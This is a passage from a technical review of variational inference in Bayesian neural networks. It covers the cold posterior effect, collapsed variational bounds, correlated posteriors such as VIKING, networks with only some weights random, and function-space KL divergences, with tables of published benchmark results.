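Cooling addresses underfitting by improving the fit to the training data. In a tempered posterior, the average training log-likelihood of the sampled networks changes with 1/T at a rate equal to the variance of that log-likelihood across the samples. Because a variance is never negative, lowering T either improves the average training fit or leaves it unchanged. Whether predictions on new data also improve depends on whether the T = 1 posterior underfit.

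The thesis also argues that a tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. For a classifier, one can write the tempered likelihood of a label y as a product:

p(y)^(1/T) = [ p(y)^(1/T) / Σ_c p(c)^(1/T) ] × Σ_c p(c)^(1/T)

The part in brackets sums to 1 across the classes, so it is a valid likelihood with sharper probabilities. The last factor does not depend on the label, so it can be treated as part of the prior. With two classes and T = ½, this factor is 0.5 for a network that gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.98 for a network that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The new prior therefore favours networks that are confident on the training images. In Aitchison's model, the same factor with T = 1/S is the probability that S labellers agree.

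This gives cold predictions a Bayesian interpretation but doesn't make them right. The new prior depends on the training images and on T, and people usually choose T by its score on held-out data. We also can't identify the cause from underfitting, because a weak likelihood, a bad prior and a poor approximation can all produce it.

### When the temperature stops mattering

*Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering has no influence on predictive performance. The one-weight model illustrates the role of sample size. With n observations at x = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the variance of a new label at x = 1 is 1 + T/(T + n). With one observation, this is 1.50 at T = 1 and 1.09 at T = 0.1. With 1,000 observations, it is 1.001 at T = 1 and 1.0001 at T = 0.1, so the temperature hardly affects the predictive variance.

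Large networks rarely satisfy such a condition, because they have more weights than training examples and the data leave many directions in weight space undetermined. The sample can also be small early in training, as in Bayesian Q-learning, where an agent estimates the future reward of each action and has little data at first. *Priors Matter* tested Bayesian Q-learning on a set of simplified video games, with five temperatures and 50 random seeds each, and found that colder posteriors performed better. This may be surprising, because cooling reduces the uncertainty that an agent needs to decide what to explore.

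### The effect of the inference method

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues varied both the prior and the inference method. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation, to rule it out as a cause. With each inference method, they tried Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors and cooled the whole posterior from T = 1 to T = 10⁻⁷.

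The shape of the prior had almost no effect on accuracy or the best temperature, but the inference method had a large effect on both. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, the two mean-field methods, had a pronounced cold posterior effect. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Particle methods, which train a set of networks together while pushing them apart, depended much less on temperature and often matched or exceeded SGD. Cooling reduced the mean-field methods' disadvantage, but they still had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures.

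This study is the most directly relevant to variational inference. Without data augmentation, the cold posterior effect largely disappears in sampled networks but remains strong in mean-field networks. The natural explanation is the mean-field approximation, and Cheng and colleagues point to the excess predictive variance that Odgers and colleagues found in linear models.

The study had no exact posterior for these networks. It also kept the scale of each prior fixed, so it tests the prior's shape but not its width. The particle methods may depend little on temperature simply because a small set of networks, each near a good solution, can't spread out as widely as the exact posterior at T = 1 and so behaves as if it were already cold.

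### Exact and variational posteriors

An exact posterior can predict best at a temperature below 1 because of faults in the model, such as augmentation that weakens the likelihood, too much assumed label noise, curated labels or unsuitable priors. The same faults affect a variational posterior for that model. Both kinds of posterior can underfit.

Two causes apply only to variational posteriors. Mean-field predictions have too much variance near the training data, and wide networks return to the prior. Minibatch noise and the missing accept-or-reject step affect only approximate samplers, and the 2020 checks suggest that they matter little.

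A search for the best T on held-out data can't separate these causes because it returns only one number. Linear regression experiments can separate them because the exact posterior is available. Odgers and colleagues used the correct prior and noise level and still found a best temperature below 1 for mean-field predictions near the data, so the approximation must be the cause. Adlam and colleagues also found one below 1, but with exact inference and an inflated noise level, which means the cause was the model. A mean-field image classifier trained with augmentation probably has both approximation error and a misspecified model, and we can't learn much about the size of either from its best T.

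## Learned priors, correlated posteriors and divergences between functions

Lowering the temperature scales down the whole KL term, regardless of what contributes to it. Other remedies keep the term's coefficient and change what it measures. They let the prior adapt to the data, allow correlations in q, leave most network weights out of the KL term, or compare distributions over functions instead of weights.

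### Integrating out the prior's parameters

In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues treat the prior mean of each weight as unknown. Each weight has a prior with variance 1 around its own mean, and that mean has a Gaussian prior around zero with variance α. For any q over the weights, the best distribution over the prior means has a formula. Substituting it into the ELBO removes the prior means, and a weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ then adds

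½ (r μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² − ln r), with r = 1/(1 + α)

to the KL term. At r = 1 this is the usual formula. At r = 0.05, the value they suggest as a default, moving a mean from 0 to 1 adds 0.025 nats instead of 0.5, while narrowing σ to 0.1 still adds 1.81. Every weight also adds a fixed 1.5 nats, which does not affect training because it is the same for every q.

The smaller penalty on the means helps mainly with over-pruning. Units that q has switched off still add some noise to the predictions, because their output weights are not exactly zero. In a network with 50 hidden units trained on 200 house-price records, only four units were modelling the data, and removing the others one by one improved the test likelihood. With the new objective, the biases of the unused units moved to about −2, where a ReLU unit mostly outputs zero. That shift adds 0.1 nats per bias to the penalty at r = 0.05,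 compared with 2 nats under a fixed N(0, 1) prior.

The collapsed bound helps because it treats the posterior means as if the prior variance were 20 and the posterior variances as if it were 1. The paper presents its bounds as tighter, but tightness does not explain the gain. Averaging over the unknown prior mean gives each weight an N(0, 20) prior, and the ordinary ELBO for that prior is closer to the log evidence than the collapsed bound. However, that ELBO would pull unused weights towards a variance of 20, which would add far more noise.

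On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 400 units, the test error fell from 2.42% to 1.34% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.094 to 0.047. Halving the weight of the KL term instead gave 0.092. Tomczak and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on four image datasets:

| Data | Error, ordinary network | Error, mean-field | Error, collapsed | Negative log-likelihood, ordinary | Mean-field | Collapsed |
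|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.3% | 22.9% | 13.3% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 59.5% | 40.4% | 4.25 | 2.23 | 1.53 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.9% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| STL-10 | 29.3% | 66.6% | 39.8% | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

The collapsed bound is better than the fixed prior everywhere, but on STL-10 its error is ten points higher than the ordinary network's. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images in ten classes, which gives a KL budget of about 11,500 nats for roughly 11 million weights. Reducing the KL penalty on the means doesn't help much when the budget is too small for narrow weight distributions.

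Very wide networks have the same problem. In the linear network with two data points, the means vanished at a width of 6,400. At r = 0.05 a given slope adds a twentieth as many nats, so the threshold rises 400-fold, to about 2.6 million. Small variances add as many nats as before, so the predictive variance still returns to its prior value.

It is also doubtful that the ELBO can choose r. Tomczak and colleagues report that it can, but they add an exponential prior on r whose parameter is five times the number of weights. If that parameter is a rate, this prior and the fixed charge together favour r = 0.1 before any data are used. Without the prior, the objective would favour r = 1 whenever the average squared mean is below 1. This agrees with Harvey and colleagues (2026), who had to reweight the likelihood before the ELBO could learn a useful prior variance.

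### Posteriors with correlations

Allowing correlations between weights can reduce the KL by far more. In the linear regression with 1,024 weights and one data direction, a mean-field q must have a KL of about 1,850 nats to match the exact predictive variance along the data. The exact posterior has a KL of 1.8 nats, because it is narrow in one direction and equal to the prior in the other 1,023.

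Storing all correlations between a million weights would take 10¹² numbers, so practical methods use a restricted form. A matrix Gaussian has one covariance matrix for the rows of a layer's weight matrix and one for its columns. Low-rank methods add a few correlated directions to a diagonal matrix. Adding them to the covariance matrix can only increase variance. The example needs a direction with less variance, so the method must add to the precision matrix instead. On the MNIST network with 400 units per layer, the best low-rank method in the 2021 comparison had an error of 1.54%, between the errors of standard mean-field inference and the collapsed bound.

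VIKING, the 2025 method by Fadel and colleagues, uses correlations between all the weights but has only two variances to learn. It splits weight space into directions that leave the loss on every training example unchanged, to first order, and directions that change it. Drawing a network takes four steps:

1. Draw a vector of independent N(0, 1) noise, one number per weight.
2. Find the closest vector to it that changes no training loss. This is a least-squares problem involving the gradient of each example's loss.
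3. Subtract that vector from the original noise to get the part that does change the losses.
4. Multiply the two parts by separate standard deviations, σ_ker and σ_im, and add both to the mean weights.

Fadel and colleagues set the prior's standard deviation equal to σ_ker, so the variance in directions that do not affect the training loss adds nothing to the KL term. There is at most one other direction per training example. For a 20-layer network with 272,000 weights and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, making σ_im a tenth of σ_ker therefore adds at most 90,000 nats. Narrowing every weight by the same factor in a mean-field q would add about 490,000 nats. The KL budget is 115,000 nats, which must also include the contribution from the means.

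Using a single σ_im is crude. In the earlier two-weight regression with one unusual training input, both directions affect the training loss, so the best VIKING posterior has the same variance in each. This is the mean-field solution, and it gives the unusual input far too little uncertainty.

The table gives some of the 2025 results. The network was trained on the clothing photographs of Fashion-MNIST, and AUROC measures how well it distinguishes them from MNIST digits. The ensemble has five networks, and the paper gives no AUROC for it.

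| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST negative log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.4% | 0.54 | 88.3% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| IVON | 83.5% | 0.82 | 89.7% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 89.4% | 0.41 | 89.6% | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| VIKING | 87.7% | 0.41 | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble | 91.9% | 0.49 | 91.0% | 0.67 | |

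VIKING's clearest advantage is in detecting unfamiliar images. For networks trained on MNIST and tested on detecting Fashion-MNIST images, VIKING's AUROC was 0.97 and IVON's was 0.95. IVON was slightly better on handwritten letters, at 0.918 to 0.913. The CIFAR-10 comparison probably overstates VIKING's performance relative to IVON, because Shen and colleagues reached 92.7% with IVON on a network of the same size. VIKING also works at a larger scale, reaching 88.7% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with a 34-layer network of 21.8 million weights, compared with 87.6% for IVON.

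The paper also reports lower calibration errors, but these can't be expected calibration errors as usually defined. Expected calibration error never exceeds the error rate plus the difference between 1 and the average confidence. For VIKING on MNIST this limit is 0.017, but the reported value is 0.096.

These results also don't show that the ordinary ELBO works with a better variational family. Fadel and colleagues found that the KL term often dominated training, especially in large networks, and multiplied it by 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ on the smaller image datasets and 10⁻⁷ for the 34-layer network. The temperature is about 0.6 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 if their log-likelihood is an average over examples, and far lower if it is a sum.

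### Making only some weights random

Giving most of a network's weights single values also removes the KL term for those weights. They become parameters of the model, like the noise variance in regression, and the ELBO becomes a bound on the evidence given their values. The KL budget then limits only the random weights, so the single-valued weights need weight decay or early stopping to limit overfitting, as in ordinary training.

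The expressiveness theorems discussed earlier already suggested that a few random weights could suffice. Sharma and colleagues also tested the idea in 2022. They trained a 28-layer residual network with mean-field inference over different sets of weights, and averaged five draws for each prediction:

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
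|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| all | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| first layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| output layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| output layer and last block | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

The network with all its weights random did worse than the ordinary network, which has none, even though the settings for both had been tuned and those for the partly random networks had not. Making only the first or output layer random mostly just avoids this loss. Only the network in the last row has a clearly better likelihood than the ordinary network.

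The benefit was easier to see on a one-dimensional regression problem with about 1,000 points. A mean-field network with a random output layer became much less certain between clusters of data, while the fully random network, with 200 times as many random weights, did not. With HMC and about 50 points, sampling only the first layer gave similar uncertainty in the gap to sampling every weight, and training was about seven times faster. On UCI regression data, sampling more of the weights with HMC helped at first. Beyond some point, sampling still more made no difference on random splits and hurt on splits that held out the middle of the data.

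The output layer is a popular choice because inference there is easy. For regression with fixed features and Gaussian noise, the output weights have an exact Gaussian posterior, so a variational Gaussian with full correlations can match it and make the ELBO equal the log evidence. Sharma and colleagues point out that with Gaussian output weights the prediction is always Gaussian, whatever the shape of the true distribution. Two inputs with the same features also get the same uncertainty, even if only one of them resembles the training data.

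More recent results support the approach. The last-layer Laplace approximation matched VIKING's likelihood on CIFAR-10 in 2025, and Cong and colleagues improved calibration using models in which only the small correction matrices had random weights.

### Comparing functions instead of weights

Many weight settings compute the same function, and the KL term charges for distinctions between them that never affect a prediction. In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence between the distributions over functions that q and the prior produce. They prove that

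KL(Q ‖ P) = the supremum, over all finite sets X of inputs, of KL(Q_X ‖ P_X)

where Q_X and P_X are the joint distributions of the network's outputs at the inputs in X.

When the same network maps both weight distributions to functions, the KL divergence between the resulting function distributions is never larger than the one between the weight distributions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, since applying the same function to two random variables can't make their distributions easier to tell apart. The ELBO for functions is therefore at least as close to the log evidence as the ELBO for weights, as Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*.

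Measuring the divergence between functions instead of weights can make the KL term much smaller. Kurle and colleagues' model predicts the average of K weights. With 1,000 weights and ten identical observations, a mean-field q that predicts as well as the exact posterior has a KL term of about 2,070 nats over the weights. The function is a single number, and the divergence between its posterior and prior is 2.6 nats for any K. When the objective uses this divergence, a mean-field q with accurate predictions is optimal at every width.

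But if every weight setting gives a different function, the divergence between functions equals the divergence between weights, so switching to it changes nothing. This holds for linear regression when inputs can point in any direction, so a mean-field q with 1,024 weights still has far too much variance along the data. One could compute the divergence only at inputs on the data line, where the exact variance contributes 1.8 nats. The mean-field q would then become narrow in every direction, including those with no data, because the divergence would not penalise narrowness there. The benefit of using a divergence between functions therefore depends heavily on the inputs at which one measures it.

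Sun and colleagues can't search all finite sets of inputs, so they use a minibatch of training inputs plus random inputs from the region where they want predictions. They also tried choosing the inputs that maximised the divergence, but these tended to lie near the training data, and the network no longer followed the prior elsewhere. If the set contains every training input, the objective is a lower bound on the log evidence. A smaller set can underestimate the divergence, so the objective may no longer be a lower bound and the network is more likely to overfit. They therefore favour a larger weight on the KL term, whereas the usual practice is to reduce it. On 20 points from the curve x³, Bayes by Backprop's predictions changed greatly as the network grew, while the larger function-space networks gave similar predictions.

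The random inputs also address the missing uncertainty between clusters. Suppose that under the prior, the output in the gap has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the outputs at the data. Shrinking that standard deviation to 0.03 in the approximate posterior adds 3 nats to the divergence between functions without improving the likelihood. In the earlier two-layer example, the weight-space ELBO was more than 40 nats higher for the narrow output.

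### When the divergence is infinite

This approach is appealing mainly because it allows a Gaussian process as the prior, which states beliefs directly about functions, such as how smooth they are. Burt and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is then infinite for common networks and any non-degenerate Gaussian process, meaning one that can vary independently at arbitrarily many inputs. This is because a network with k weights can produce only a k-dimensional set of outputs at more than k inputs, and the Gaussian process assigns that set zero probability. Burt and colleagues also prove that the divergence is infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths.

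The same problem arises with only two outputs. Suppose the prior makes them independent and N(0, 1), but q always makes them equal. The KL formula includes the logarithm of the area that q covers, which is zero, so the divergence is infinite even though q gives each output the same mean and variance as the prior.

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) avoids an infinite KL divergence by producing both distributions over functions from weights of the same network. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between them is finite whenever the divergence between the weight distributions is finite. But the prior is again a distribution over weights, so the method can't use a Gaussian process prior. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability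 has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, keep the Gaussian process prior and the form of the KL. They linearize the network around the mean weights, which makes its outputs jointly Gaussian. They then compute the KL between the outputs and the prior at M inputs, after adding γM to every variance on both sides. This leaves no direction with zero variance, so the KL is finite.

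The divergence added by each missing direction depends on the added variance γ. For two equal outputs, the divergence is 2.0 nats at γ = 0.01 and 10.8 nats at γ = 10⁻¹⁰, the value they mostly use. Each hundredfold reduction in γ adds another 2.3 nats per missing direction. The objective is therefore a regularised training loss, not an estimate of the evidence.

On 11 regression datasets, the method had an average rank of 1.5 for test log-likelihood among six neural methods, compared with 2.0 for the method of Sun and colleagues and 3.5 for mean-field inference. For image classifiers, Cinquin and Bamler trained on Fashion-MNIST and measured how often a threshold on predictive entropy correctly separated its test images from MNIST digits. The threshold was right 80.5% of the time for mean-field inference and 85.3% for their method with a mix of training images and random noise as measurement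 inputs. With images of handwritten Japanese characters as measurement inputs, it was right 99.7% of the time, but the negative log-likelihood on Fashion-MNIST rose from 0.260 to 0.294. These characters look much like handwritten digits, so the 99.7% figure applies when one knows roughly what the out-of-distribution inputs will look like.

### Costs and comparisons with exact predictions

The collapsed bound takes no more computation than ordinary mean-field training. VIKING runs ten iterations of a linear solver for each draw, each with a backward pass, so a training step takes roughly ten times as much computation. Making fewer weights random saves memory and usually time. With M measurement inputs, the regularised divergence requires operations on M × M matrices, and the computation grows as M³. Cinquin and Bamler used 500 measurement inputs for regression but only 20 to 25 for images.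 With 100 inputs on the Boston house price data, training took 44 seconds, compared with 38 for mean-field inference.

These studies do not compare the collapsed bound or VIKING with an exact posterior, so the methods' better test scores could come from better mean weights or from better uncertainty. The HMC experiments by Sharma and colleagues compare test scores of partly and fully random networks, which are different models with different exact posteriors.

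Function-space methods have had the most direct tests. Burt and colleagues tested them on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior has a formula and the weight-space and function-space divergences are equal. Estimating the divergence at random sets of inputs led to some overfitting. When they also estimated its gradient from samples, as Sun and colleagues do, the result moved further from the exact posterior, and much further on two of the datasets.

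Cinquin and Bamler measured the Wasserstein distance between approximate predictions and those of an exact Gaussian process with the same prior. The table includes a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data with 100 points and uses no neural network. Smaller values are better:

| Dataset | Regularised divergence | Sun and colleagues' method | Sparse Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
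| Energy | 0.0035 | 0.0037 | 0.0042 |
| Wine | 0.057 | 0.122 | 0.017 |
| Yacht | 0.0036 | 0.0052 | 0.0035 |

The regularised divergence came closer to the exact predictions than the earlier method on all four datasets, but only slightly on energy. The sparse Gaussian process was at least three times closer than the regularised divergence on concrete and wine. The largest of the four datasets has 1,599 records, and exact Gaussian process inference was infeasible on the regression datasets with 8,000 or more.
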